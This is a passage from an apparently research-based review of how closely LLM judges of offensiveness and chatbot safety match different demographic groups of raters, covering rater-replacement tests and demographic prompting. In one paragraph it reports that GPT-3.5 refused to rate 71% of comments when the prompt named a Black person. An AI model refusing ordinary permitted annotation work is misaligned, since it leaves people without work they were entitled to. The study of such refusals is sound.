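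Individual raters varied considerably in how closely they matched GPT-4, and group membership explained little of this variation. The standard deviation of raters' correlations with GPT-4 was 0.107 across all 112 people, and within groups it ranged from 0.075 among Latinx women to 0.132 among Asian men. Some groups therefore varied more than the whole pool, whereas members of the same group would vary less if ethnicity and gender largely determined who agrees with GPT-4.

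### Whom 23 open-weight judges resemble

The larger datasets available for this comparison are mostly not about AI systems. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) used 43,402 ratings from 971 people, who had judged how offensive Reddit comments are, how polite workplace emails are and how intimate tweets are. Only the offensiveness task is close to judging harm. They tested 23 models whose weights anyone can download, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Eleven were base models, which have only been pretrained, and twelve were instruction-tuned, which means they were trained further to follow instructions.

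Instead of taking one answer from each model, Occhipinti and colleagues recorded the probability it gave to each of the five possible answers. They compared these probabilities with the rating distribution of each demographic group, using the earth mover's distance. This is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it moves along the scale:

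score = 1 − distance ÷ 4

If half of a group rates a comment "not offensive" and the other half picks the next step up, while the judge puts all its probability on "not offensive", half of that probability would have to move one step to match the group. The distance is therefore 0.5 and the score is 0.875, where 1 is a perfect match.

With no instructions about whose view to take, the judges matched White raters best. The gap between their scores for White and Black raters averaged 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones, equivalent to moving 36% and 19% of the probability by one step on the rating scale. On the three tasks combined, every model was closest to college-educated raters. The judges matched men and women almost equally well, with gaps below 0.01. Most base models were closest to the oldest raters, while most instruction-tuned models were closest to the youngest.

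This profile is weaker when instruction-tuned models judge offensiveness, the task that matters most here. The gap between White and Black raters fell to 0.023, and three of the twelve models didn't show it at all. The education pattern reversed, with nine of the twelve closest to raters with a high school education or less. The profile also shifts on questions further from harm. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compares models with people on whether conduct is legally reasonable, and finds the models closer to White and educated people, but also to older people and men.

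### Rater numbers

Some of the gap is an artefact of how many people rated each text. Each text had about six raters on average, and many had only one Black or Asian rater. Suppose that in every group half the members would answer 2 and half would answer 4, and that a judge predicts exactly this. The judge scores 1 against a group with many raters. But if a group's only rater answered 2, half of the judge's probability has to move two steps, from 4 to 2, so the judge scores 0.75. It would look biased against the group with fewer raters even though the groups hold identical views.

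Occhipinti and colleagues checked for this by keeping one random rating per group for each text and repeating the comparison 20 times. The base models' gaps shrank a lot, and a few changed direction. The instruction-tuned models' gaps also shrank, but all of them remained closer to White raters than to Black raters. This difference makes sense because base models spread their probability over many answers, so they benefit most from comparison with a group whose ratings are also spread out. A judge that was certain of 3 in the example would score 0.75 against both groups. In a second check, the team ignored the spread and compared only the judge's most likely answer with the group's most common one. All the instruction-tuned models still agreed more with White raters than with Black raters. The direction of their bias therefore seems real, but 0.047 overstates its size.

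The same problem weakens an earlier result. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Choi and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models with group averages on POPQUORN, the dataset used for the offensiveness and politeness tasks in the 23-judge study. All nine were closer to White raters than to Black or Asian raters. But an average of one or two people is noisier than an average of several, so even an unbiased judge would tend to be further from the averages of smaller groups.

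### Individual variation

Comparing the judge with one person at a time avoids the problem with averages. Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, also using POPQUORN. They took three ratings of each text and measured how far each rating was from the model's answer on the five-point scale. Their regression gave every text and every rater its own baseline, as did the statistical model that Homan and colleagues used.

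Black raters were still further from the models than White raters were. The extra distance on offensiveness was 0.22 points for GPT-4o and 0.19 for Claude, and on politeness it was about 0.15 for both. Gender made no significant difference, but age did on offensiveness, where each year added roughly 0.01 points to the distance. Rounding makes that figure imprecise, but the effect over 40 years could exceed the gap between Black and White raters.

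These effects are small compared with the differences between individuals. Demographic traits together explained about 1.5% of the variance in the distance between raters' and models' ratings, compared with 32% once the baselines for texts and raters were included. On offensiveness, the raters' baselines had a standard deviation of 0.23 for GPT-4o and 0.27 for Claude. Two people picked at random from the same group would therefore typically differ by 0.26 to 0.30 points in how far their ratings are from the model's, which is more than the average gap between Black and White raters.

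As in PluriHarms, the share of variance that demographics explain depends on how much the items differ. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) examines tweets that were rated for sexism. Black raters' odds of calling a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those of White raters, yet demographics and unexplained error together made up only 8% of the variance.

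### Difficult items and other datasets

Three studies that share a dataset can't confirm one another's results. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2025) combined POPQUORN with four other datasets on offensive language or hate speech, for about 220,000 ratings in all. It tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the open model Solar.

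Only the gap between White and Black raters was in the same direction in all five datasets. GPT-4o mini's ratings correlated more strongly with White raters' averages than with Black raters', by between 0.05 and 0.25. The models matched women slightly better than men in four datasets and men better in the fifth. They matched Asian raters nearly as well as White raters in one dataset and much less well in another. A study of any one of these datasets could therefore have reported a gap between women and men, or between Asian and White raters, that another dataset would contradict.

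Differences in the number of raters probably inflate these correlation gaps too. In DICES-350, GPT-4's safe-or-unsafe verdicts correlated at 0.59 with the full pool. If its errors are unrelated to those of individual raters, its verdicts should correlate at only about 0.30 with one random rater and 0.42 with the average of three. That difference of 0.12 would arise without any bias, and it is larger than the smallest gaps that Alipour and colleagues report.

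Their other analysis uses individual labels rather than averages. It predicts whether a model and a rater chose exactly the same label, which they did about 60% of the time. A regression using only the dataset and the rater's gender and ethnicity fitted poorly, with a pseudo-R² (a rough measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.015. This rose to 0.213 when the team added the item's difficulty (measured by how much its raters disagreed), the rater's strictness relative to others, the rater's agreement with their own group, and the label the rater gave. Models matched people much less often on difficult items.

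With these controls, the gap between Black and White raters grew slightly, to the equivalent of a 57% match rate for Black raters compared with 60% for White raters. Uneven difficulty therefore doesn't seem to be its source. The gap for Asian raters shrank but stayed significant, and the small advantage for Hispanic raters disappeared.

Alipour and colleagues conclude that these other factors account for more of the variation than demographics do. Their results support this but don't show that the group differences are spurious. A rater's strictness and label both come from the rater's own answers. If Black raters find more comments offensive than White raters do, these two controls capture part of that difference, so holding them constant removes some of what the study was meant to measure. Item difficulty is a safer control. The regression also has no separate baseline for each rater, so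 it treats hundreds of ratings from one person as independent, which probably makes its p-values too small.

They didn't account for whom a comment attacks. *Rating the Raters* (2026) tested whether model judges apply the same threshold for hate whichever group a comment targets, and found that they mostly don't. It used a Rasch model, which estimates the severity of each comment separately from the strictness of each rater. The judges generally had a higher threshold for comments about gay people than their overall strictness would predict. For comments about Black people, the more capable models generally had a higher threshold than expected, and the less capable ones a lower threshold. A judge's distance from Black raters may therefore depend on how many of the test comments are about Black people, and a newer model won't necessarily be closer.

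## Statistical tests of whether a model can replace a rater

A model that resembles some raters more than others might still rate as well as another person hired for the task. Since 2025, researchers have published three statistical tests of whether it does, each with a yes-or-no result for a given model and task. All three compare the model with human raters rather than with a fixed pass mark.

### Why a score against the majority label isn't enough

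Human raters often miss the majority label too, so the highest accuracy a judge could reach against it is unknown. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, add that researchers have no agreed cut-off for such scores, so even a precise score doesn't settle whether to replace a rater. An evaluator needs a human score for comparison. The most convenient one is the raters' agreement with each other, but that comparison favours the judge.

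He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, demonstrate this with data from software engineering. In one of their datasets, nine students had rated how readable 124 pieces of code were. The model Mistral Large agreed with the median of the nine ratings at 0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha, while the students agreed with one another at only 0.23. The model seems to have beaten the people, but a median smooths out personal quirks, and only the model got to be compared with it. When the team compared each student with the median of the other eight, agreement rose to 0.40. The gap between 0.28 and 0.40 wasn't statistically significant, but the model's apparent lead had gone. (The earlier comparison of GPT-4 with the median DICES-350 rater avoids this problem, because it scored both against the pooled average.)

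Testing only on disputed items can also make a model look better than it is. If an evaluator selects items because certain raters disagreed on them, those raters will necessarily have low agreement on those items, and almost any new rater will look good by comparison. On disputed summaries of computer code, GPT-4-turbo appeared to outperform the human raters by 0.26 in one programming language and 0.30 in another. When He, Shan and colleagues put a held-out human rater in the model's place, the human's apparent advantage was even larger, at 0.48 and 0.39. Evaluators of harm often seek out disputed content, so they could easily make this mistake. The DIVE team largely avoided it by using policy raters to find disputed images and different people to rate them.

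Across the three software datasets, the best judges from the original studies scored below the matched human figure overall, and newer models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not consistently do better. Those results may not apply to ratings of harm, but the two statistical problems can affect any kind of rating.

### The Alternative Annotator Test and the Statistical Turing Test

The Alternative Annotator Test removes one rater at a time and checks, for each item, whether the model or the removed rater is closer to the remaining raters. A tie counts in favour of both. The model beats the removed rater if it does at least as well on enough items, with an allowance because it is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 10 percentage points against crowd raters, 15 against trained workers and 20 against experts. A model passes if it beats at least half of the raters with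 statistical confidence.

They tried six models on ten datasets, none of which is about harm, and at least one model passed on nine of them with some form of prompting. But they prove that the ideal judge under this test always gives the majority answer, or the mean for numerical ratings. For the example chatbot reply that most of the older raters marked unsafe, the ideal judge still answers "safe". A judge therefore does well on this test by matching the pool, even where that means ignoring a group.

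Lopsided ratings can also distort the result. In one dataset of news summaries, raters gave the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. The small model Mistral-v3 also gave mostly top scores. It was the best judge by the test's measure, although its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human ones. Calderon and colleagues propose giving rare answers more weight. Harm ratings would need that correction whenever most of the content is plainly safe.

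*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) presents the Statistical Turing Test, which measures agreement within the whole panel. The test replaces each person with the model in turn, recalculates Krippendorff's alpha each time, and checks whether the average is close to the all-human alpha. The permitted difference is a fraction of the gap in alpha between two separate groups of people. A model fails if it lowers or raises agreement too much, because either change would distinguish it from a person.

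GPT-4o mini passed this test on film ratings but failed it on the truthfulness of political statements about COVID-19. The failure is odd because agreement barely changed, from 0.098 among people to 0.100 with the model. Random answers lowered it only to 0.090. When people agree this little, and replacing one rater affects only a small part of a large panel, the test can hardly distinguish a good substitute from a useless one. The margin was also unstable, averaging 0.034 with a standard deviation of 0.030 across repeated runs.

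Both tests require the same people to rate many of the same items, which often isn't possible in crowd projects. Eleven of the 20 datasets that Omar and colleagues collected for their own test did not meet this requirement.

### How AltRA-Test works

Omar and colleagues designed AltRA-Test for datasets in which different people rate different items. It needs at least three human ratings per item and doesn't use the raters' identities. One round goes as follows:

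1. Draw items at random, putting each one back before the next draw, until the sample is as large as the original set. Some items will appear several times and others not at all.
2. For each item drawn, pick three of its human ratings at random.
3. Copy this panel of three and replace one rating, chosen at random, with the model's.
4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha across all the human panels, and again across all the mixed panels.
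5. Subtract the human figure from the mixed figure, then add a margin.

The margin is a tenth of the human disagreement:

margin = 0.1 × (1 − human agreement)

Omar and colleagues run 300 rounds, and a model passes if the final figure is above zero in about 95% or more of them. Unlike the Statistical Turing Test, the standard version doesn't penalise a model for raising agreement.

Human agreement on DICES-350 was 0.20, so the margin is 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.08. This allows agreement in the mixed panels to fall as low as 0.12.

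This allowance is more generous than it looks, because the model supplies only one of the panel's three ratings. Of the three pairs in the panel, two include the model and one consists of two people. If the model gives each answer about as often as the raters do, the panel's agreement falls by only two-thirds as much as the agreement between the model and a person. A fall of 0.08 for the panel therefore corresponds to a fall of 0.12 in the pairs that include the model. If raters agree with each other at 0.20, the model could agree with them at just 0.08 and still be at the edge of the allowance.

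Sampling error makes the test stricter than that in practice. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B lowered agreement on DICES-350 to 0.16, well inside the margin, but failed because too many rounds fell below the cutoff. Judging by the published results, a model needed an average of roughly 0.18 to pass with 300 conversations.

Omar and colleagues chose the 10% figure by simulating raters and models with known error rates. With 200 items, 98% of the models that made fewer errors than the people passed the test, as did about 1% of those that made more. The test also worked well on one real dataset with known correct answers, in which people had sorted photographs into categories such as cats and trucks. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. However, the photographs had correct labels and most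 of the simulations assumed one correct answer per item, whereas items rated for harm may not have one.

### Results on 20 datasets

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on text, images, audio and video, though not every model could handle every format. With the default prompt, which has the model reason before answering, 71 of the 201 pairs of judge and dataset passed (35%). When they counted each judge's best prompt, 95 passed (47%). The second figure is probably a little too high, because each judge had up to five attempts at the same items and some will have passed by luck.

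Whether a model passed depended more on the dataset than on the model. Every model passed on star ratings for restaurant reviews, and none passed on Measuring-Hate-Speech, a set of comments rated for severity of hate speech. The models that passed with their best prompts on ConvAbuse, a set of chatbot conversations rated for abuse, included Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna. Passing on one kind of harmful content is therefore weak evidence that a model can replace raters on another.

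The failures on Measuring-Hate-Speech varied in severity. Human agreement there was 0.53, so the margin was 0.047. With the default prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro lowered agreement to 0.50. That fall is within the margin, but 300 comments were too few to establish this with confidence, so Gemini might pass with more. Google's much smaller Gemma-3-4B plainly disagreed with the raters, lowering agreement to 0.27.

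Replacing a person with the model raised agreement in 49 of the 71 passes. If the raters' disagreements are mostly errors, this is welcome, because the model follows their shared judgment more reliably than the typical person does. If the disagreements reflect different views of harm, the increase can mean that the model has replaced a minority opinion with the majority one.

### A judge that follows only the larger group

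Omar and colleagues examined this possibility by simulating ten raters split into two groups, from nine and one to five and five. Each group had its own correct answer for every item, and its members made random errors around that answer. The simulated judges followed the larger group, the smaller group or a mixture of the two.

A judge that followed only the larger group often passed, sometimes even when it made somewhat more errors than the human raters. A judge that followed only the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated, even if it made fewer errors than the human raters. When nine raters belong to the larger group and one to the smaller, 70% of randomly drawn panels of three include nobody from the smaller group, so its views hardly affect the result. The difference in pass rates disappeared as the groups approached equal size.

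One remedy is to run the test separately on each group's ratings. This requires at least three ratings of each item from every group tested, which rules out many datasets. It also increases the number of tests. If a judge had a 90% chance of passing in each of 13 groups, and the results were independent, it would pass in all 13 only about a quarter of the time.

When the evaluator doesn't know who gave each rating, Omar and colleagues propose failing any judge that raises or lowers agreement by more than the margin. This variant needs far more data. Even with a slightly wider margin of 12.5%, a simulated judge exactly as error-prone as the people passed only 7% of the time with 100 items and 52% with 300. A judge that fails also isn't necessarily worse than a person, since it may be more consistent.

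This variant also does not ensure that a judge represents the smaller group. A judge that follows the larger group too closely will raise agreement, but one that follows it with some random errors can leave agreement unchanged. The variant measures only how much the judge agrees with the pool, so an evaluator still needs to know the raters' groups to find out whose views the judge has missed.

### DICES-350, group by group

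DICES-350 is the only one of the 20 datasets that meets the requirements of all three tests. Omar and colleagues also used it to try testing by group, dividing the raters into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and ethnicity. Four of the 11 models tested passed on the whole pool of raters with their best prompts.

| Model | Agreement after the swap (people alone: 0.20) | AltRA-Test, whole pool | AltRA-Test, within each group | Statistical Turing Test, whole pool |
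|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.22 | passes | passes in all 13 | fails |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.20 | passes | fails among Latinx raters | passes |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | passes | fails among Latinx raters | fails |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.19 | passes | fails in three groups, including Latinx raters | passes |

Gemma-3-12B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, was the only one to pass in every group. However, it failed the Statistical Turing Test because it raised agreement. It clearly passed a one-sided version of that test, which checks only whether agreement falls. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna passed the Statistical Turing Test but failed among Latinx raters. No model therefore passed in every group and also passed the Statistical Turing Test.

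The Alternative Annotator Test was much more lenient, and nine of the 11 models passed it. One of them was Llama-3.2-3B, which had brought panel agreement down to 0.14 at best. This may be partly because the test doesn't correct for chance. About 60% of the verdicts in DICES-350 are "safe", so a judge that always answered "safe" would match a random rater about 60% of the time. Two raters with an alpha of 0.20 would match each other about 58% of the time, so on raw agreement that judge would look like a good replacement for a rater.

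AltRA-Test corrects for chance, but its margin grows as human agreement falls, so at very low agreement it too can pass a useless judge. In simulations, a judge that answered at random never passed when human agreement was between 0.1 and 0.2. It passed in 6% to 12% of runs when agreement was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in most runs below that. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2, which is the level of agreement in DICES-350. Agreement was lower in eight of the 13 groups, with a minimum of 0.14 among White raters.

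Some of that disagreement may come from careless work. Omar and colleagues used all 123 raters, including the 19 whom the DICES-350 team had excluded for poor quality. Those 19 probably lowered the measured agreement, which widens the margin and makes the test easier to pass.

Low agreement also makes the group results hard to compare, because a judge must agree more closely with raters to pass the test in groups whose members agree more with each other. Latinx raters agreed with one another at 0.25, so by the same arithmetic as before, a judge would need to agree with individual Latinx raters at about 0.14 to stay within the margin. For White raters, it would need only 0.01. A judge that agreed with both groups at 0.10 would be within the margin for White raters but outside it for Latinx raters.

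The higher bar doesn't fully explain the failures, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra both passed when compared with Black raters, who agreed with one another almost as much (0.24) as Latinx raters did. These two models may well have matched the Latinx raters slightly less closely. But the failing results were only just below zero, and small changes to the test can reverse results that close to zero. When Omar and colleagues used panels of ten instead of three on the whole pool, three more results on DICES-350 changed from fail to pass.

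The three failures among Latinx raters are also weaker evidence than three independent findings would be, because they all rest on the same 22 people. AltRA-Test resamples the conversations but not the raters, so one or two atypical raters could have caused all three models to fail.

Repeating the test with new Latinx raters would be the best check. DIVE could support a similar test for images, since it has enough ratings of each image from every ethnic group, and each group has well over 100 people.

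## Experiments that tell the judge which group to represent

If an uninstructed judge's ratings are closer to those of White raters than to those of Black raters, an obvious remedy is to tell it which group to represent. Demographic prompting does this by adding a short profile to the prompt, such as "you are Black" or "you are 35 to 39 years old", and keeping the rest unchanged. If this worked, a company could run one model with 30 profiles and get ratings much like those of DIVE's 30 groups, at a small fraction of the cost and without showing anyone distressing images. It could also cover groups that are hard to recruit.

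Telling a judge which group to represent could plausibly work, because language models learn from text by people of many backgrounds and might contain information about how groups react that only comes out when a prompt asks for it. But they also learn from what outsiders write about a group, and a profile could bring that out instead. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) cites research in which models caricatured the people they were supposed to simulate. Occhipinti and colleagues used that paper's data and prompt format to test profiles on the same 23 judges whose ratings without profiles they had compared with each group's.

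### One comment and two profiles

Occhipinti and colleagues used the same score as for the uninstructed judges, 1 minus a quarter of the earth mover's distance between the judge's probabilities and a group's rating distribution. Adding up each distribution from the lowest answer gives two running totals, and the distance is the sum of the gaps between them at the first four answers.

The example is a Reddit comment saying that religious old men in politics should stop telling women what to do with their bodies. Four men and four women rated how offensive it was. Two of the men chose the second-lowest answer and two chose the middle one. Two of the women chose "not offensive at all", one chose the middle answer and one chose "very offensive". The two groups have the same average rating and differ only in how their ratings are distributed.

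With the profile of a man, Llama 3.1 70B put 12%, 46%, 28%, 13% and 1% of its probability on the five answers. The first four running totals are 0.12, 0.58, 0.86 and 0.99, compared with 0, 0.50, 1 and 1 for the men. The gaps add up to 0.35, and 1 − 0.35/4 is 0.91. The profile of a woman scores 0.67 against the women. The same arithmetic fills in the other combinations:

| Profile in the prompt | Match with the four men | Match with the four women |
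|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Man | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Woman | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Each profile improved the model's match with its own group. But the "man" profile matched the women better than the "woman" profile did, because the "woman" profile made the model put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all", which only half of the women had chosen. Without a profile, the model had rated the comment as much more offensive than either group did on average, so the moderately lower rating under the "man" profile was closer to both groups.

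One comment with eight raters is weak evidence, but it illustrates a problem with the score. A profile can improve the judge's match with a group just by correcting an error the judge makes about everybody. To find out whether the judge's ratings reflect the group's own view, an evaluator also has to check whether another group's profile would have improved the match as much, or whether the ratings moved by the amount that the group differs from other people.

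### Who gained and who lost

In the full study, each profile named one or two characteristics out of gender, age, race and education. Occhipinti and colleagues scored every judge, with and without the profile, against the same group's ratings, which gave about 268,000 comparisons per model.

Profiles improved the match for 10 of the 11 base models, by 0.014 on average. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, they helped five, made no difference to two and hurt five, and the average effect was almost zero. The base models started 0.077 behind the instruction-tuned models, so they had more room to improve. Companies usually use instruction-tuned models as judges, so the result for those models matters more.

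Although the average effect was near zero, profiles brought the instruction-tuned judges slightly closer to White raters and men over the three tasks, and took them further from Black raters, Asian raters and women. These losses were largest on offensiveness. Telling a judge that it was Black lowered its match with Black raters by 0.074, and the profile of a Black woman lowered the match with Black women by 0.087 (95% interval 0.051 to 0.132). The drop of 0.087 is equivalent to moving 35% of the judge's probability one step further from Black women's ratings. On politeness, profiles did not lower the match with any minority group.

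Larger models didn't respond better to profiles. Among the instruction-tuned judges, size correlated strongly with the overall match (0.85 on a logarithmic scale of size), but across all 23 judges its correlation with the effect of a profile was only 0.02. The losses also appeared when the prompt was worded differently. In a second version, a short interview in which the judge introduces itself by race, age or gender, profiles made the instruction-tuned judges worse for all 16 groups.

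Sun and colleagues earlier found a similar pattern when they asked nine models how offensive "a White person" or "a Black person" would find a comment. Naming White raters reduced the error in predicting their ratings for eight of the nine models. Naming Black raters reduced it for three, increased it for three and made no clear difference for the other three. The effects ranged from 0.18 points less error for GPT-3.5 to 0.31 points more for Mistral-7B, on a five-point scale. Both studies use POPQUORN, so neither independently confirms the other.

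Refusals make the older results harder to interpret. GPT-3.5 failed to give a valid rating for 71% of the comments when the prompt mentioned a Black person, compared with 23% for a White person and 1% when it named no group. Its improvement for Black raters may therefore be based on a small and unusual part of the data. GPT-4 always answered. Naming Black raters made no clear difference to its error on offensiveness but raised its error on politeness by 0.13 points. Refusals can't explain the losses in the 23-judge study, where instruction-tuned models put at least 99.7% of their probability on the five permitted answers.

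### A push in the ratings

Occhipinti and colleagues also checked whether each profile moved the judge's average rating by the right amount. If Black raters find comments slightly more offensive than other people do, a faithful profile should raise the judge's ratings by the same amount. The table gives both figures for the instruction-tuned judges, with the five answers converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

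| Group | Offensiveness: group's difference from the average | Offensiveness: shift caused by the profile | Politeness: group's difference from the average | Politeness: shift caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 | −0.001 | +0.051 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.027 | +0.029 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 | +0.005 | +0.020 |
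| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 | +0.001 | +0.009 |

On offensiveness, the profile for Black raters moved the judges' ratings in the right direction but about 50% too far. The profile for women raised the judges' ratings by 0.039, although women's own ratings were almost exactly average.

On politeness, the shifts had little to do with the groups. Black raters found the emails the most polite, but their profile raised the judges' ratings the least. Asian raters found the emails less polite than average, but their profile raised the ratings instead of lowering them. All five profiles raised the ratings, which helped because the judges had started far too low, at 0.38 compared with 0.58 for people. Across profiles and judges, the match tended to improve more when the ratings rose more (a correlation of 0.75). On offensiveness, the match tended to worsen more when the ratings rose more (−0.93). That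 correlation was almost the same among judges with identical profiles (−0.92), so differences between the groups can't be the reason for it.

Telling the judge which group to represent seems to have raised its ratings in general, which helps when they started too low and hurts otherwise. If the judge had captured each group's viewpoint, its ratings would have risen for some groups, fallen for others, and barely changed for women.

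The case is weaker for offensiveness than for politeness, though, because the racial profiles put the three groups in the right order on offensiveness, with White raters lowest and Black raters highest. So the profiles seem to reflect some real information about average differences, in exaggerated form.

Part of the loss for Black raters may also arise because the judges' ratings were already too high without a profile. Suppose a judge rates all comments 0.05 above the average of all raters. Black raters' average is 0.052 above that same average, so the judge matches them almost exactly without a profile. A profile that raised its ratings by the correct 0.052 would leave them 0.05 too high for Black raters. Something like this may have happened with the profile for Black men on offensiveness, which shifted the judges' ratings by 0.063, close to the real difference of 0.061, but still made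 the match worse. An evaluator who wants to use profiles should therefore correct the judge's overall level first.

### The large gain on DIVE

The most impressive result for demographic prompting comes from the image ratings in DIVE. Rastogi and colleagues had a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma score the 1,000 prompt-image pairs. They wrote a separate prompt for each of the 30 groups, telling the model to take that group's perspective, such as that of an Asian woman from Generation X. For each group, they then measured Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, between the model's scores and the group's ratings.

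The average correlation rose from 0.024 without demographics to 0.23 with them. Ignoring ties, this means the model and the raters ordered about 62 of every 100 pairs of images the same way, compared with 51 without demographics. Adding five rated examples to the prompt left the average at 0.23.

But the demographic prompts also explained that 0 meant safe and 4 meant very unsafe, while the baseline prompt asked for a harmfulness score between 0 and 4 without defining either end of the scale. A small model could easily use an undefined scale inconsistently. The baseline's correlation was so close to zero that the model probably failed to rank images by harm from anyone's point of view. The scoring rule may have widened the gap too. The researchers recorded a score of −1 whenever the model didn't state its verdict in the required form, so a prompt that led to more such failures would have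 had a lower correlation.

The gain was also about the same for each gender, age band and ethnicity, between 0.19 and 0.23. One would expect this if most of the gain came from the explanation of the scale, but real knowledge of 30 different viewpoints could also produce equal gains.

The experiment shows that a better prompt helped a small model rate images, though Rastogi and colleagues describe the improvement as small and inconsistent. It does not show that naming the groups caused the improvement. To test that, researchers could add the explanation of the scale to the baseline prompt and compare each group's prompt with other groups' ratings, as in the example of the four men and four women. If the prompt for older White men predicted the ratings of young Black women as well as the women's own prompt did, the profile would have added nothing specific to the group.

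### Asking which group objects more

If a judge is asked only about the difference between two groups, a general shift in its ratings can't improve its answers. Movva and colleagues asked GPT-4 such a question about the 350 chatbot conversations in DICES-350. The prompt explained the original rating task, named two groups and asked which had found the chatbot's last reply less safe, on a scale from 1 to 5, with 3 meaning no difference. They compared White raters with Black, Asian and Latinx raters in turn.

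For all three pairs, the correlation between GPT-4's answers and the real difference was close to zero. Movva and colleagues then looked only at clear cases, comparing conversations where the minority group's share of "unsafe" verdicts was more than 20 percentage points above White raters' share with conversations where the gap was under 3 points. GPT-4's predictions for the two sets didn't differ significantly.

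But some of those clear cases were probably due to chance. Suppose a third of all people would call a reply unsafe, whatever their ethnicity. With about 24 raters in each group, a given group's rate would still be more than 20 points higher about 7% of the time. That would be about 25 of 350 conversations, and each set that Movva and colleagues compared needed only 20. The test therefore can't fully show whether GPT-4 lacks knowledge or the data lack stable differences.

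They also tried ordinary demographic prompting. GPT-4 usually gave the same rating whether or not the prompt named a group, and when the rating did change, it didn't move closer to the group's own. Asking it to rate for two groups side by side worked no better. When they asked it to pick the group that would object most, it often declined to answer or didn't choose just one. A newer model might do better on the same questions.

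### Richer profiles and better prompts

These failures may occur because "Black" or "woman" alone describes a person in too little detail. *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025) reports that more detailed personas improved the detection of hate speech against most of the six minority groups it covered. Detection was also more accurate with personas from the targeted group than with personas from outside it. But a model can detect hate speech accurately without matching how a group's members rate it, especially when they disagree with each other.

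Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tested whether adding characteristics to a rater profile improves a model's agreement with raters. They gave five open models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, every combination of the characteristics in each dataset. The dataset on the toxicity of online comments had eight, including religion, politics and whether the rater was LGBTQ. Four of the models agreed best with raters when the profile had one to three characteristics, and the fifth did best with no profile. For Mistral-7B, one of the four, chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.276 to 0.323 when the profile gave LGBTQ status and politics.

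The full profile's failure to come first is weaker evidence against long profiles than it looks, because there is only one full profile, compared with 28 possible pairs of characteristics and 56 sets of three. But there are even more sets of four (70), and none of the models did best with four. Longer lists of demographic facts therefore don't seem to work best, at least for small models. It's also hard to know in advance which facts to include, because how strongly a characteristic predicted people's own ratings was not significantly related to how well the models did when the profile included it.

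Profiles helped less on the other tasks. For politeness, four of the five models did best without one. For offensiveness, three did, while Qwen2.5-7B improved from 0.205 to 0.256 when the profile gave the rater's race. Sun and colleagues found that, for the same model and dataset, naming Black raters sharply increased error and naming White raters reduced it. These results can both hold because most people in the dataset are White, so overall agreement can rise while the match with Black raters gets worse.

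Rewording the prompt may help more than adding facts to it. *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling* (2026) finds that persona prompts beat a prompt without one overall, and that tuning the wording for each model and persona improves results further. It also finds that models given a persona answer "non-offensive" more often. If the models had been calling too many comments offensive, that change alone would raise their accuracy for most groups. The 23-judge study has the same ambiguity, although its profiles tended to push instruction-tuned judges the other way.

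### Reasoning about the group first

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* that earlier studies often looked for the benefit of demographic profiles in predictions of individual ratings, where it's hardest to see, and gave models too little guidance on how to use the profiles.

A person's rating combines what people in general think of the text, how the person's group differs, and everything particular to that person. A profile can help predict only the first two parts, but the third is by far the largest. No single characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation among raters of the same text, and in DICES the maximum was 1.7%. Averaging a group's ratings shrinks only the personal part, so an improvement too small to notice in predictions of individual ratings can become visible in predictions of group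 averages.

To test this, they prompted nine models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on DICES and two datasets of offensive text. Each model estimated what share of a broad crowd would object, then answered yes or no on whether a particular rater would. When given that rater's profile, the model also predicted whether the rater would be more or less likely to object than the crowd. In a third version, the model first reasoned about how someone with that profile might react to the text.

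| Measure | No profile | Profile | Profile with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual ratings: balanced accuracy (0.5 is chance) | 0.587 | 0.589 | 0.588 |
| Group averages: rank correlation | 0.269 | 0.295 | 0.301 |
| Group averages: mean squared error | 0.263 | 0.230 | 0.235 |
| Pooled averages: rank correlation | 0.434 | 0.526 | 0.543 |
| Pooled averages: mean squared error | 0.191 | 0.132 | 0.128 |

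As predicted, profiles made almost no difference for individuals and a modest difference for group averages. The biggest gains were for the pooled average, which would be odd if the models had learned how groups differ. With a profile but no reasoning, the models predicted no group difference in the vast majority of cases, yet still did much better on the pooled average.

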